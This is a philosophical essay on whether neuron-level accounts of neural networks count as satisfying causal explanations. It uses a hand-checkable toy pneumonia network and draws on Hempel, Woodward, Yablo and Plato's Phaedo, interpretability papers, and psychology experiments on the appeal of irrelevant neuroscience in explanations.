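# Whether neural networks admit satisfying causal explanations: neuron-level attributions and the demand for closed-form explanation

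## What does it mean to explain why a network gave an answer?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small calculations. It learns its behaviour from examples, so no programmer writes the rules it ends up with. Hospitals already use networks to screen mammograms and to look for disease in the retina, and a patient or doctor who gets an answer from one may well want to know why it gave that answer. Interpretability research tries to find out. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number it computed on the way to a diagnosis, but the printout rarely satisfies the person who asked why.

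### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron, the network's unit of computation, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number (its weight), adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input, and researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. Without the non-linear function, a stack of a hundred layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, in which each input adds the same amount whatever the other inputs are.

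In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) use the example of an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network receives the image as a long list of numbers, each layer processes the previous layer's output, and the final output is the most probable grade.

A network's weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them automatically. The program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a little in the helpful direction. This procedure is called gradient descent. After many thousands of such steps, a network can do well even on examples it was not trained on. The breast-density network was trained this way on 41,479 mammograms.

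People understand how a neural network is trained far better than they understand the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can learn how such code works in a course, whereas the trained network consists of millions of weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

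### A toy diagnosis network

A network small enough to check by hand makes the rest easier to follow. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1. Input x1 is 1 if the patient has a fever, x2 is 1 if the chest X-ray shows an opacity (a pale patch on the lung), and x3 is 1 if the staff took the X-ray with a portable scanner. Two neurons take these inputs, and a final sum gives a score:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
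h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3 - 1)
score = 2·h1 + 2·h2 - 1
```

The output is "pneumonia" when the score is above 0 and "no pneumonia" otherwise. The weights are invented rather than learned through training.

If a patient has a fever and an opacity, and the X-ray came from the portable scanner, all three inputs are 1. Then h1 = ReLU(1 + 1 - 1) = 1, and h2 is 1 by the same sum. The score is 2 + 2 - 1 = 3, and the output is "pneumonia". A table can list all eight possible patients.

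| Fever (x1) | Opacity (x2) | Portable scanner (x3) | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | no pneumonia |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | no pneumonia |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | no pneumonia |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 | no pneumonia |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 | no pneumonia |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | pneumonia |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | pneumonia |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | pneumonia |

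The network outputs "pneumonia" whenever there is an opacity along with a fever, a portable scanner or both. The example includes the scanner because it can be correlated with pneumonia without causing it. If staff use the portable machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, portable scans and pneumonia would tend to occur together in that hospital's records, and a network trained on those records could learn a weight that reflects the correlation.

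### A black box with the lid off

People often call large neural networks black boxes, though nobody would say that of the toy network, which is made of the same parts. The term properly describes a device whose inside one cannot see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers know a network's weights exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can change any number inside it at any point. Biologists have no such access to a cell. Yet researchers still struggle to understand how networks work. Lillicrap and Kording complained in 2019 that nobody could say how an image network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. Interpretability research has made some progress since then, but Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and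 what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

Philosophers considered a version of this puzzle long before large networks existed. Laplace's demon is an imaginary intelligence that knows every law of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, so it can calculate everything that will happen. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, asked whether the demon's scientific knowledge would be complete or would still lack something. Anyone who has a network's weights is in the demon's position with respect to that network.

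### Deducing an answer and changing it

Whether the demon can explain things depends on what an explanation is. The modern debate starts from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), who held in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a statement of the circumstances. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then climbs. The circumstances are the glass tube, the mercury in it and the hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand with heat, mercury much more than glass, and that heat takes time to get through the glass. Together, these imply that the mercury will drop and then climb.

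Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on an argument that explains an event by deducing it from laws. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must need the laws, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. An argument that meets all four could have been used to predict the event if someone had made it beforehand. Hempel later wrote in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that such an argument gives understanding by showing that the event "was to be expected". This account is usually called the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful".

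A network easily meets these conditions. Erasmus and colleagues show that the breast-density system's classification follows from its weights, its architecture, the input values and the rule that the most probable class becomes the output. In the toy network, the three equations and the threshold serve as laws. The weights support claims about what the output would have been for a different patient, though it may seem odd to call the weights of a single program laws. Hempel, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, treats support for such claims as a mark of laws, one that "all the pears in this basket are sweet" lacks. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that networks of any size are already explainable, because extra premises make a deduction harder to understand but don't stop it from being an explanation.

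This seems to be a correct reading of the model, and it also shows how weak the model's requirements are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets out the standard counterexamples. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, but we can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Similarly, men who take birth control pills do not become pregnant, without exception, but the pills are not the reason.

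Both faults carry over to the toy network. A score of 3 is possible only when all three inputs are 1, so one can deduce the patient's fever from the score. Every patient who has a fever, an opacity and a surname beginning with a vowel gets the output "pneumonia", so one can also deduce the output from premises that include the irrelevant surname.

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, proposed a test that catches both. An explanation has to show what would have happened if things had been different. The textbook derivation of the electric field around a long charged wire passes this test. The same reasoning gives the field for a larger charge or for a wire bent into a circle, and it shows that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron.

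Such questions can mislead when two things share a cause. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm, and in a loose sense there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen. But moving the needle by hand does not prevent the storm, because air pressure drives both. Woodward therefore counts only changes made by an intervention. To test whether X causes Y, one uses an intervention that is solely responsible for the change in X, affects Y only through X if at all, and is not correlated with Y's other causes. If Y then changes, X is one of its causes. A causal explanation in this sense is an account of which factors would have changed the outcome if they had been different, and how. It does not have to cite a law, so the question about the weights no longer arises.

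In a hospital, interventions as clean as that are hard to arrange. In a network they are trivial: overwrite one number, leave the others alone and run the arithmetic again. For the patient with three 1s:

- With the opacity set to 0, the score falls from 3 to -1 and the output flips.
- With the fever set to 0, the score falls to 1 and the output stays as it was. The scanner behaves in the same way.
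- With fever and scanner both set to 0, the score is -1 and the output flips.

The surname does not explain the score, because changing the surname does not change the score. Deducing the patient's temperature from the score does not explain the temperature either, because overwriting the score does not change the temperature.

These answers hold only over a limited range. "Fever adds 2 to the score" is true only for patients whose X-ray shows an opacity; if the X-ray is clear, fever adds nothing. Woodward calls a generalization invariant under an intervention if it still holds after the intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of Hooke's law, which correctly describes a spring's pull until someone stretches the spring too far.

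A harder difficulty in the list is that neither the fever nor the scanner changes the output by itself, though each plainly contributes to the score. Woodward avoided such cases in 1997 by considering only general patterns, because single events with more than one sufficient cause raise well-known problems. Those problems return with networks, because someone asking about their diagnosis is asking about a single event.

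### Four things a person may be asking for

The portable scanner shows how easily a question about the network can be confused with a question about the patient. Use of the scanner is a cause of the network's output, although, like the barometer, it does not cause the condition it is associated with. For a patient with an opacity and no fever, changing x3 from 1 to 0 changes the output from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", but moving the patient to the fixed machine would not cure the disease. Someone who asks why the network gave an answer may want the mechanism, the evidence in the case, a justification or the history of training, and a good answer to one of these questions may be useless as an answer to another.

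Engineers mostly want to know the mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt philosophers' definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. For the patient with three 1s, the mechanism is that fever and opacity together made h1 fire, opacity and scanner together made h2 fire, and the two activations brought the score to 3.

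A doctor is more likely to want the evidence that this patient has pneumonia, which is the fever and the opacity. The scanner and the fever contributed equally to the score, so an account of the mechanism has to list both. But as evidence, the scanner is at best a hint that colleagues thought the patient too ill to move.

Explaining an answer is different from justifying it. Hempel distinguishes questions that seek an explanation from questions that seek reasons for belief. If someone says "He must have died of a heart attack" and a listener asks why, the listener wants grounds for thinking it true. A request for an explanation takes the truth of the thing for granted. Hempel adds that a good explanation of a fact also supplies grounds for believing that fact, which can mislead people about a diagnosis network. The arithmetic explains why the network output "pneumonia" and gives excellent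 grounds for believing that it did, but whether the patient has pneumonia is a separate question. Salmon warned that failing to distinguish requests for justification from requests for scientific explanation causes endless confusion, and this confusion appears fairly often in arguments about medical AI.

A network's track record can justify believing its answers even when we don't know how it produces them. Erasmus and colleagues report that, in clinical use, the breast-density network agreed with expert assessments of whether tissue was dense in 94 per cent of cases. A radiologist might reasonably rely on that figure without having seen the network's weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this kind of trust to trust in an oracle that has been right before. They want people to believe an output because of the content of the explanation inside the model, which is a more demanding aim.

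The history of training explains how the network came to have these weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Salmon a distinction between explaining an event by the causes that led up to it and explaining it by the inner workings that constitute it. Training history provides the first kind of explanation. If a trained version of the toy network gave weight to the scanner, this might be because portable scans and pneumonia went together in the records. That is a causal explanation too, since different records might have produced a different weight. Barez and colleagues survey several methods for estimating which training examples influenced a given output. Lillicrap and Kording thought that, for the time being, people understood the training procedure better than any other part of a network.

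### Two complaints

Someone who asks for the mechanism and gets a complete and correct account of it may still object that the causes are of the wrong kind. The explanation "h1 and h2 fired" is tolerable because the equations are short enough to show that h1 stands for a fever together with an opacity. The neurons of a trained network have no labels, so it helps little to learn that the diagnosis would have been different if the activation of neuron 4,117 in the twelfth layer had been lower.

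The other objection is about length. A person may want the network's behaviour in closed form, meaning a finite expression built from familiar operations and short enough to read, but such an expression may not exist. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position, and any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve play. They suspect that networks that deal with the everyday world are more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and such facts can't be derived from a shorter description. They leave open the possibility that someone will find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly.

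Answering one complaint would not answer the other. An explanation could involve millions of neurons even if each had a clear meaning, and a one-line formula could be full of quantities that no doctor recognises. Neither complaint applies to the toy network, because its two neurons have plain meanings and a single sentence covers all eight patients.

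## Why does naming the neurons that fired leave people unsatisfied?

People complained that an explanation can list true causes of the wrong kind long before computers existed. In Plato's *Phaedo* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates makes this complaint about explanations that cite his own body, while awaiting execution in prison.

### Bones and sinews

In Plato's account, Socrates once heard a reading from a book by Anaxagoras, an earlier philosopher, who held that mind arranges and causes all things. Socrates hoped to learn from the book why it was best for the earth to be flat or round, but found that Anaxagoras explained things by air, ether and water instead. He compares this to saying that Socrates acts with intelligence, and then explaining why he is sitting in prison by describing how his joints and sinews let his legs bend. That description is true, but it omits that the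 Athenians decided to condemn him and that he judged it right to stay and take the penalty. If he had judged otherwise, he says, his bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago. He grants that he could not act without bones, but insists that a cause is different from the thing without which it could not be a cause.

Socrates' argument works because his anatomy is the same whether he stays or runs. "The network has 18 layers" would be a bad answer to a patient for the same reason, since it is true whatever the diagnosis. "Neuron 4,117 fired" is a better answer, because the neuron might not have fired for a different patient. Similarly, a full physiology of Socrates would include the state of his brain, which would presumably have been different if he had been about to flee. Someone who defends the complete record can therefore accept everything Socrates says about bones.

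### Why this and not that

His remark about Megara suggests a more useful idea, that many why-questions contain an unstated comparison. Philosophers call these questions contrastive because they ask why one thing happened rather than another. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel used the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton. In prison, a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. A good answer to a contrastive question cites a difference between the two cases that explains why their outcomes differ.

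The toy network outputs "pneumonia" for a patient with a fever, an opacity and a portable scan. The explanation for that output depends on which other patient we compare this one with.

| Comparison patient, with output "no pneumonia" | Inputs that differ | What explains the different output |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and portable scan, clear X-ray | Opacity | The opacity |
| Opacity only | Fever, scanner | The fever or the scanner (either is enough) |
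| None of the three | All three | The opacity, with at least one of the others |

This fits the earlier interventions, in which removing the opacity flipped the diagnosis but removing the fever alone or the scanner alone did not. So for this patient, the opacity is the only single input that explains why the diagnosis was pneumonia rather than no pneumonia. For a patient with an opacity, a portable scan and no fever, the scanner also explains the diagnosis, and a doctor would want to know that.

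Some questions about why a network gave one output rather than another have no answer. The toy network computes no score for bronchitis, so nothing in it explains why it output pneumonia rather than bronchitis. A doctor who diagnoses one has usually considered the other, and people may wrongly assume that a network has done the same.

Contrast helps us choose among causes, but it doesn't show that neurons are the wrong causes to choose from. In the table's first comparison, h1 and h2 are both 1 for our patient and both 0 for the other patient. "h1 and h2 fired" is therefore a correct contrastive answer, but it would still leave our patient unsatisfied.

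### Pegs and pigeons

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made an argument, in a 1973 article and again in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975), that applies even to a complete and correct record of which neurons fired. In the earlier version, as Lugg summarises it in *Putnam on reductionism*, a square peg slightly less than an inch across goes through a one-inch square hole but not through a one-inch round hole. Geometry and the rigidity of the peg explain this, since the opposite corners of the peg are more than an inch apart. The same result could be deduced from the position of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam denied that this deduction would explain it, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features and not bury them in irrelevant information.

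Stephen Yablo's work on mental causation offers a way to identify irrelevant details. In his example, Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. Woodward, who discusses the case in *Proportionality* (2021), notes that "it was scarlet" is too specific an explanation of the peck, because it fails to convey that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "It was coloured" is too broad, since she ignores blue, while "it was red" is proportional to the effect.

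In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo says that one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first present and the second absent. Redness screens off scarletness, because the pigeon Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. A proportional cause screens off every more detailed version of itself and is not screened off by any less detailed version.

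For the patient with three 1s, "h1 and h2 both fired" fails this test because either one would have been enough. The proportional cause is that at least one fired or, in terms of inputs, that there was an opacity and either a fever or a portable scan. A printout of a large network's activations is too detailed in the same way as a description of the exact pigment of Sophie's target. Slightly darkening one pixel in the corner of an X-ray could change thousands of the activations, usually without changing the diagnosis.

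Philosophers disagree about whether a causal claim that is too specific is false or just incomplete. Yablo thinks that "scarlet caused her to peck" is false. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected with a function that gives 6 for an input of 3 and also for an input of 22. It seems wrong to deny that the input of 3 caused the 6 just because 22 would have done so too. Similarly, the toy network's threshold gives "pneumonia" for scores of both 1 and 3, but a score of 3 still produced this patient's output. Woodward agrees with the objection and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his view, the claim about scarlet is true but omits what Sophie would do with other reds. Likewise, "h1 and h2 fired" is true but omits that either would have been enough and that both depended on the opacity.

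An explanation can also be too general. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses a version of the pigeon case in which food, a tickle under the chin or an electric current in the brain would also make the bird peck. "A red target, or food, or a tickle, or a current" is then more general than "a red target", but a worse explanation. One proposed remedy is to prefer natural categories to patched-together ones, which would count against "a fever or a portable scan", the category the toy network responds to when there is an opacity. If a trained network has learned such categories, an accurate explanation of its answers has to use them, even if they look unnatural to a doctor.

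The survey also reports that Woodward's later account drops the penalty for needless detail. A complete physical description would then be the best explanation, but Woodward replies that nobody ever has one, so the best explanations available in practice are high-level. That reply is fair for pegs and pigeons but fails for neural networks, because anyone with the weights has the complete description. If we are right to want something other than the full record of a network, the reason must be what people can take in or what they are trying to find out.

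### Causes and reasons

Part of Socrates' complaint was that he wanted to hear why he thought it best to stay, which no amount of detail about his sinews would explain. A reason in this sense is a consideration in favour of something and, unlike the tightening of a sinew, it can be a good or bad one.

Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that reasons are causes. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. For Davidson, the person acts for that reason only if it causes the action. "He stayed because he thought it right" therefore means both that the judgment makes his staying intelligible and that it caused him to stay. An engineer can test a causal claim about a neural network by intervening on the network, but it is harder to test whether a cause makes the network's behavior intelligible.

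An old worry is that such explanations are causally idle. If nerves and sinews already guarantee that Socrates sits, his judgment seems to make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes the modern form of the problem as how mental properties could be causally relevant to what a body does. Networks raise a similar question, because the arithmetic already guarantees the output. Yablo replies with another pigeon, trained to peck at crimson patches. A patch's being crimson guarantees the peck, yet nobody concludes that its redness was irrelevant. He also borrows an example from W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different brain states would count as wanting that, and no manageable anatomical description would pick out just those states. However, *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues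 that proportionality cannot resolve this worry about higher-level causes.

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We take the physical stance when we work from its physical state and the laws of nature, the design stance when we work from how the program is meant to function, and the intentional stance when we work out what a rational player with its information and goals would do. Dennett thought only the intentional stance was practical for a good chess program.

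The design stance is enough for the toy network, because "h1 detects a fever with an opacity" leaves nothing to add. A list of neurons without their functions doesn't provide even a design-stance explanation. A doctor using a large diagnosis network may have little choice but to take the intentional stance, and risks crediting the network with the reasons a good doctor would have had.

### Neurons as reasons

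*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) proposes a way to calculate reasons from neurons. It treats a neuron as a reason for belief, as black clouds are a reason to expect rain.

The method starts with a set of cases, such as images with their correct labels. The neuron's activations on all the cases, written as a list, are its reasons vector. A proposition such as "the image shows a 3" corresponds to the set of cases in which it is true. Each case gets a starting probability. One then multiplies that probability by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation on the case, and rescales so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Cases that make the neuron fire become more probable. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition A is

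```
strength = ½ · ln( odds of A afterwards / odds of A beforehand )
```

and a negative strength means that the neuron counts against A. To interpret a group of neurons, one adds their vectors together.

Suppose the toy network's eight possible patients are equally probable. Neuron h1 is 1 for the two patients who have both a fever and an opacity, so each of those two now counts e (about 2.72) times as much as before. The odds of a fever were 4 to 4 and become (2 + 2 × 2.72) to 4, or about 1.86 to 1. The strength for a fever is half the natural logarithm of 1.86, or 0.31. The strength is also 0.31 for an opacity, 0.5 for a fever and an opacity together, and 0 for a portable scan. These strengths agree with the plain reading of h1 and show how one neuron can support several propositions to different degrees.

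Hornischer and Leitgeb first applied the method to LeNet, a small image network they trained to recognise handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. Using 1,024 labelled images, they found weak reasons in the early layers and strong ones in the later layers. Then, for images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations the opposite way. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer. Making the network classify other images as a chosen digit was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits. When they trained the network with an added penalty for weak reasons, that rate rose to between 60 and 80 per cent for all ten.

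They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative with 91.2 per cent accuracy. Here the "neurons" were positions in the list of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. Changing the numbers at ten of the 896 positions in the last layer flipped 97.9 per cent of correct "positive" answers and 98.6 per cent of correct "negative" answers.

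These interventions are good evidence for the second of Davidson's claims, that the neurons help produce the answer. But they are drastic, since they multiplied the values at some positions by roughly −7 in a layer that directly affects the model's choice of word.

The method gives less support to the claim that the neurons make the answer intelligible. Suppose a hospital's records agree with the toy network about all eight patients. Then h1 supports "pneumonia" with a strength of 0.38, and so does h2, the neuron that responds to an opacity on a portable scan. The method measures how closely a neuron's activity is associated with a label in the chosen cases. A doctor would reject the scanner as a reason for the diagnosis because of what they know about pneumonia, but the activations and labels do not contain that knowledge.

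### A sound diagnosis and a lucky one

Two patients both have pneumonia. One has a fever and an opacity, and the other has an opacity and a portable scan. The toy network diagnoses both correctly, with a score of 1 each time. Neuron h1 fires in one case and h2 in the other, but the sums are otherwise identical. We would call the first diagnosis sound and the second lucky, but nothing in the equations distinguishes a sound diagnosis from a lucky one.

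Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this problem extends to any purely mathematical or statistical description of a language model. Some philosophers, whom they call deflationists, say that we should describe models only in these terms. Queloz and Beckmann accept that such descriptions are correct, but they consider a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and has to decide how far to trust its diagnosis. They argue that the same descriptions apply equally to an accurate diagnosis and a ludicrous one, so the doctor could not tell which one they had even from a complete specification of the computation.

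Suppose the doctor tries to avoid talking about understanding. They might call everything the model does pattern-matching, but then they have to separate patterns that follow the causes of the disease from superficial ones. They might rely on test scores, but a model can score 95 per cent on a benchmark by using shortcuts. They might ask how the model has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what the disease is, which is what they were trying to find out.

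So the doctor has to ask whether the process inside the model responds to the things that would change the disease, whether it still succeeds when the case varies, and whether its answers about symptoms, complications and treatment fit together. Queloz and Beckmann point out that philosophers have already proposed each of these properties as a mark of understanding. They conclude, in what they call the reintroduction argument, that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones will bring back the concept of understanding, even if they avoid the word.

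The toy network supports the first half of the argument, since its arithmetic does not separate the sound diagnosis from the lucky one. I think the second half is less secure. Telling our two patients apart requires knowing that a fever is evidence of pneumonia and that the choice of X-ray machine is not, but it does not require saying that the network understands anything. Engineers likewise distinguish a sound bridge from one that has merely been lucky so far without crediting the sound bridge with understanding. Queloz and Beckmann would answer that the debate was always about these distinctions and the trust we base on them, so a deflationist who accepts them has conceded the debate. That may be so, but then much of the remaining dispute is about whether to use the word "understanding". Either way, the doctor needs to know how the computation relates to the disease, which a list of activations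 does not show.

### The case for the neuron

Reductionists, who hold that lower-level sciences such as physics can in principle account for whatever higher-level sciences explain, can reply that the dissatisfaction is a fact about us. Lugg suggests that someone could insist that a deduction is an explanation and deny that explanations have to be revealing. On that view, a patient who hears which neurons fired has received an explanation but does not find it illuminating. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises the related argument that physics cannot explain what the higher-level sciences explain because many physical arrangements can produce the same higher-level state. Thomas Bontly attributes the preference for proportional causes to general features of how we use language, not to causation itself.

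This is partly right. Which contrast matters depends on the person asking, as in the example of the priest and the robber. People's tastes also vary, and finding out what satisfies them takes experiments. In 2021 Woodward knew of only one set of experiments relevant to proportionality, published by Lien and Cheng in 2000. They found that proportionality strongly influenced people's judgments.

But once someone has chosen a question, the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Removing the opacity flips the toy network's diagnosis, but removing the fever does not. A reply that omits this difference leaves out a fact about the network.

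Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed that describing what single nerve cells do and how they respond to one another is enough to understand how the nervous system functions (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *David Marr*). David Marr disagreed. A lecture slide on his views, *David Marr's Concept of a Computational Theory*, compares this approach to trying to understand how a bird flies by studying only its wings, without a theory of lift.

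An engineer who has to repair a network may well side with Barlow. "It relies on the scanner" correctly describes the toy network's fault, but the engineer also has to know that the reliance runs through h2. Deleting h2 from the final sum leaves a score of 2·h1 - 1. This changes the output for only one of the eight patients, the one with an opacity and a portable scan but no fever, who now gets "no pneumonia". If that patient does have pneumonia, the repaired network will miss it. Hornischer and Leitgeb could likewise edit the language model only because they knew which numbers to change.

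Higher-level explanations are not always more general, either. Ned Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* compares two explanations of a computer error. One cites a glitch in the program and covers every machine that runs it, whatever the hardware. The other describes the hardware, so it can cover errors caused by vibration, which a description of the program leaves out, and it reveals similarities between machines that run quite different programs. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most important level depends largely on what researchers want to do, such as control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

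Sometimes a list of neurons is quite a good answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which does many kinds of addition with the same 28 neurons in layer 18. When someone asks it which month comes eight months after June, those neurons add 8 and 6, and later layers turn 14 into February. Being told that those 28 neurons fired is informative to anyone who knows that they do the adding.

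## What kinds of explanation do patients, doctors and courts accept?

Psychologists have found that people often like an explanation of human behaviour better when it mentions the brain, even if the mention explains nothing. This is surprising because most people don't know what any particular neuron does, in a model or in a brain, and so have little reason to find an answer about neurons satisfying.

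### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg and colleagues published the best-known experiments on this in 2008. Participants read a psychological finding and an explanation of it, then rated how satisfying the explanation was. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation said that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read the same explanations with an added remark that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

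*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of Weisberg's team, which tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience.

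In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (2016), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether the appeal of irrelevant detail in explanations is specific to neuroscience. They ranked six fields from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics, and wrote explanations that either stayed within a field or added irrelevant detail from the field below. One item asked why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that males see other males as a threat and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The lower-level version added that aggression goes with high testosterone. The two versions differed by no more than four words, so that length could not account for the result.

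The participants, 147 online workers and 112 students, rated each explanation from −3 to 3. Explanations with lower-level detail averaged 1.26, and those without it averaged 1.04. Explanations with the detail scored higher in five of the six fields, though only psychology's result was statistically significant on its own. In social science they scored lower, at 0.90 compared with 1.13. Quality made a much larger difference, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. Among the online workers, the added detail mainly raised the ratings of bad explanations, from 0.52 to 0.99.

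Later work supports a small effect of adding neuroscience to explanations, with exceptions. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was. Väth and colleagues also ran a classroom exercise with 887 students, which tested only explanations of the curse of knowledge. Students rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest, at 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the same explanation with neuroscience scored 0.28. In their online study of 430 people, who rated a wider range of explanations, neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

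A related claim, that pictures of brains are persuasive, has failed to replicate. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined the original data with ten new experiments and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. They also mention an experiment in which meaningless mathematics raised readers' opinion of research abstracts, so formulas may sway people as much as neuroscience does. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people thought the same neuroscience study sound if its result matched their existing beliefs and criticised it if it didn't.

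None of these experiments used artificial neurons. Their results are also consistent with the complaint about neuron-level answers, because Weisberg's participants read about the brain alongside an ordinary explanation, whereas a patient who is told "neuron 4,117 fired" gets no other explanation. People could find a bare list of neurons disappointing even if they found "the network's deeper layers detected signs of infection" more satisfying than they should.

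The closest evidence about AI comes from Xu and colleagues (2026), who gave 623 lay people AI help in judging whether moles were cancerous. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They also trusted explanations written by a language model, whether right or wrong. This is a similar weakness, though it concerns vagueness rather than lower-level detail.

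### Simple, long and empty explanations

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo showed in 2007 that people also like explanations with few causes. She described an alien with two symptoms, which either one disease alone or two diseases together could have caused. People preferred the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to accept the pair, though most switched when the probabilities clearly favoured two diseases.

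Preferring few causes is often sensible, since a patient is usually less likely to have two independent illnesses at once than one. It is riskier when explaining a network. "Your X-ray showed an opacity" is a simple explanation of the toy network's diagnosis, but the network outputs "no pneumonia" for a patient who has an opacity and nothing else.

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations that cited more causes and explanations that merely added a label for the thing explained. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested 322 people and found that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying. These results seem to conflict with Lombrozo's but don't directly contradict them, because someone can prefer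 one disease to two as the cause of a rash and a fever and still prefer a long account of how that disease works.

People will even accept an explanation with no content. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people in a queue for a photocopier were about as willing to let someone in for a small job "because I have to make some copies" as for a real reason. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a prototype that recommended meals, giving 30 people a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

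People also overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Väth and colleagues suspect a similar illusion among experts, some of whom gave high marks to "explanations" that only restated the result.

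So satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation has worked. A better test is what people can do with the explanation. Suppose one person hears that the toy network "found signs of lung infection", and another hears that it outputs "pneumonia" when there is an opacity along with a fever or a portable scan. The first person may be just as satisfied, but will probably be wrong about what the network outputs for a patient with only an opacity. The second can work out the output for all eight possible patients.

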